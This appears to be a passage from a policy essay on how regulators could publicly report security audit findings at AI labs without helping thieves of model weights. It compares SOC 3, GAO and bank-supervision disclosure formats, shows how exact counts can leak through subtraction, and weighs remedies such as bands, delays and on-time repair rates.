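### SOC 2 for customers, SOC 3 for everyone

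Private companies use a similar split. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accounting firm describes a company's controls and lists the tests it ran and which ones failed. The accountants' professional body restricts these reports to readers who know enough about the service to understand them. These are mainly customers, who usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

A SOC 3 report covers the same subject as a SOC 2 report, but anyone can read it. It contains the auditor's opinion, the company's own statement and a short description of the system, and leaves out the tests and their results. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, shares its SOC 2 report under an agreement and posts its SOC 3 report on its website. Readers can learn which service the auditor examined, over what period, and whether the controls met the criteria overall.

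The citizen can't learn about failed tests from the SOC 3 report. An auditor may find several and still give a favourable opinion if other controls made up for them, and the report will then look the same as one from a company that passed every test. The company also decides which system the audit covers. A lab could choose the service its customers use and leave out the research network where the evaluation account is, and neither report would mention Finding 14.

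The table shows what the public would probably read about that finding under each format.

| Format | Public wording | Would readers learn that someone may already have copied the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under government auditing standards | The auditor left out details of a weakness in access control because they could help an intruder | Only if the auditor thought that leaving this out would mislead |
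| GAO-style public version, months later | The lab did not log all access to a key component, and has now started to | They could work it out |
| Nuclear-style letter | One finding, greater than green; temporary protection is in place | No |
| New York-style split | Five accounts had permissions they did not need; the auditor told the lab about other weaknesses in confidence | No |
| SOC 3 | Nothing, unless the problem changed the auditor's overall opinion | No |

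The public learns the most from GAO's format, because the report names the kind of weakness, though only after there has been time for repairs. This format also takes the most work, since somebody has to write the report twice.

### Six labs and one subtraction

A regulator might prefer to publish only totals, as California and Illinois plan to do with incidents, but totals can still reveal one lab's count. Suppose the regulator reports that five labs have 12 open findings between them. A sixth lab joins the scheme, and the next report gives a total of 19. Anyone who knows that the first five labs' counts haven't changed can work out that the sixth has 7.

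In practice the other labs' counts will change a little, so 7 is an estimate. But people inside the industry can infer more than the public can. Before the newcomer arrived, the 12 findings could be divided among the five labs in 1,820 ways. An employee who knows that her lab has five of them can subtract those, which leaves seven findings among four labs and only 120 possibilities. If she and a friend at a second lab with four findings share their counts, three findings remain among three labs, with 10 possibilities. An auditor that works for four of the five labs can calculate the fifth lab's number exactly.

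Much larger groups don't have this problem. GAO reported that the agency overseeing US defence contractors' security recorded 815 violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities during more than 4,600 reviews in one year, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. One more contractor would hardly change these figures, so nobody could work out its record by subtraction.

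Bank supervisors publish shares instead of totals. Fed data showed that two-thirds of the largest US banks had unsatisfactory ratings in early 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Says Big Banks' Secret Ratings Will Be Reviewed* (2025). The Fed keeps each bank's rating secret, so depositors could not use the figure to pick out a bank to withdraw from. It still started a useful argument. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that critics asked why so many banks were failing on management when they had enough capital and cash. A share would reveal more about a group as small as six AI labs. If two-thirds were unsatisfactory, each of the two satisfactory labs would know that only one of its five rivals had passed.

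### Testing the remedies

The regulator could publish the total as a band, such as "10 to 14" in one report and "15 to 19" in the next. The newcomer could then have anywhere from one to nine findings, which reveals much less than an exact count of seven. But a change of band can still reveal the exact total. Suppose an employee knows her lab has closed one finding since the last report, and the published band has dropped from "15 to 19" to "10 to 14". If nothing else changed, the total must have gone from 15 to 14.

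**Suppressing small counts.** Statistical agencies often withhold very small numbers. A rule against publishing anything below five wouldn't help here, because 12 and 19 are both above the threshold, and so is the difference of 7 that readers could calculate. The rule is more useful for breakdowns, such as the number of critical findings, but readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number from the others. If the regulator published a total of 12 findings and 10 of lower severity but suppressed the critical count, readers could subtract to find that two were critical.

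A better rule would account for comparisons between reports. The regulator would never publish two totals that differ by only one or two labs, so it would leave a new lab out until at least two more had joined. With so few large developers, that might take years, and until then no public figure would include the new lab.

**Multi-year totals.** A total over several years does more to hide when a lab had problems than to hide which lab had them. If the five labs had 12 open findings at the end of each of three years, the three-year total is 36. When the newcomer joins and the window moves forward a year, the total becomes 12 + 12 + 19 = 43. The difference is again the newcomer's 7 findings. Comparing totals that don't overlap, such as 2028 to 2030 and 2031 to 2033, is harder but would still give the newcomer's average.

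A thief can still do the subtraction if publication is delayed, but the answer will be less useful. With the repair times assumed earlier, an average of fewer than one of the newcomer's seven findings would still be open after six months, but if all seven were weaknesses in how the lab is organised, about six would still be open.

Publishing SVB's figures a year late would have done less harm than one might expect, because they would still have included the 15 findings already open in March 2022, which the bank never closed.

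Bands, a comparison rule and a six-month delay should probably all be used together. But the number they protect might be of little value to an attacker, since seven findings could mean a weak lab or a thorough auditor. Counts mislead other readers for the same reason. The VA inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) contains 19 recommendations, compared with 23 for the year before. Some of the earlier ones had changed or remained open, so the drop doesn't mean that VA fixed four problems. Journalists would rank labs by such numbers anyway, and labs would then press their auditors to record fewer findings.

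### What to publish and what to hold back

The share of repairs a lab makes on time is a better number to publish than the count. A lab that met 24 of 32 deadlines in a year could report 75% without revealing how many it missed or which ones. The share should cover at least a year and all levels of severity, because a lab with only two critical deadlines that reported 50% for them would reveal that it had missed one. The regulator should also calculate the share from the auditor's original deadlines, or a lab could reach 100% by extending them.

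The number of sensitive findings still open is harder to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. GAO reported that the State Department had 95 open recommendations for its chief information officer, 71 of them sensitive. That seems harmless because the department has many systems. But if a lab has only one weight store, publishing that it has one open critical finding comes close to inviting an attack, so the count should be withheld until the repair.

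The public should also be told about the missing log in Finding 14, but only after the lab fixes it. By then the lab will be recording access, so the disclosure won't help future intruders, though it might reassure a past intruder that nobody noticed the break-in. People who could be harmed by a stolen model have a strong reason to know that the lab can't rule out a theft.

These facts seem safe to publish straight away:

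- the scope of the audit in broad terms, including important areas that the auditor didn't examine. The VA's inspector general, for example, disclosed that its auditors had assessed 24 systems at 11 facilities and in the department's cloud (VA OIG did not need to describe how to get into any of them);
- the standard the auditor used and how deeply the auditor looked;
- the name of the audit firm and who paid it, without the names of individual staff;
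- the overall opinion, with its date. VA dismissed part of its audit as "a snapshot in time", according to MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance, But Agency Disagrees*, and a date lets readers judge that complaint for themselves;
- whether the auditor left out sensitive material, why, and whether it affects the opinion;
- the share of repairs made on time, and how many of them the auditor retested.

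These should wait until the auditor has confirmed the repair:

- the kind of weakness and how serious it was;
- any published promise about security that turned out to be untrue;
- whether the lab can rule out that someone used the weakness.

And these don't seem safe to publish even then, or not for many years:

- the steps to reproduce a finding, and the names of accounts and systems;
- what the lab's monitoring misses, who can reach the weights and which supplier manages the encryption keys;
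- any comparison of labs that would show a thief which one is slowest to make repairs.
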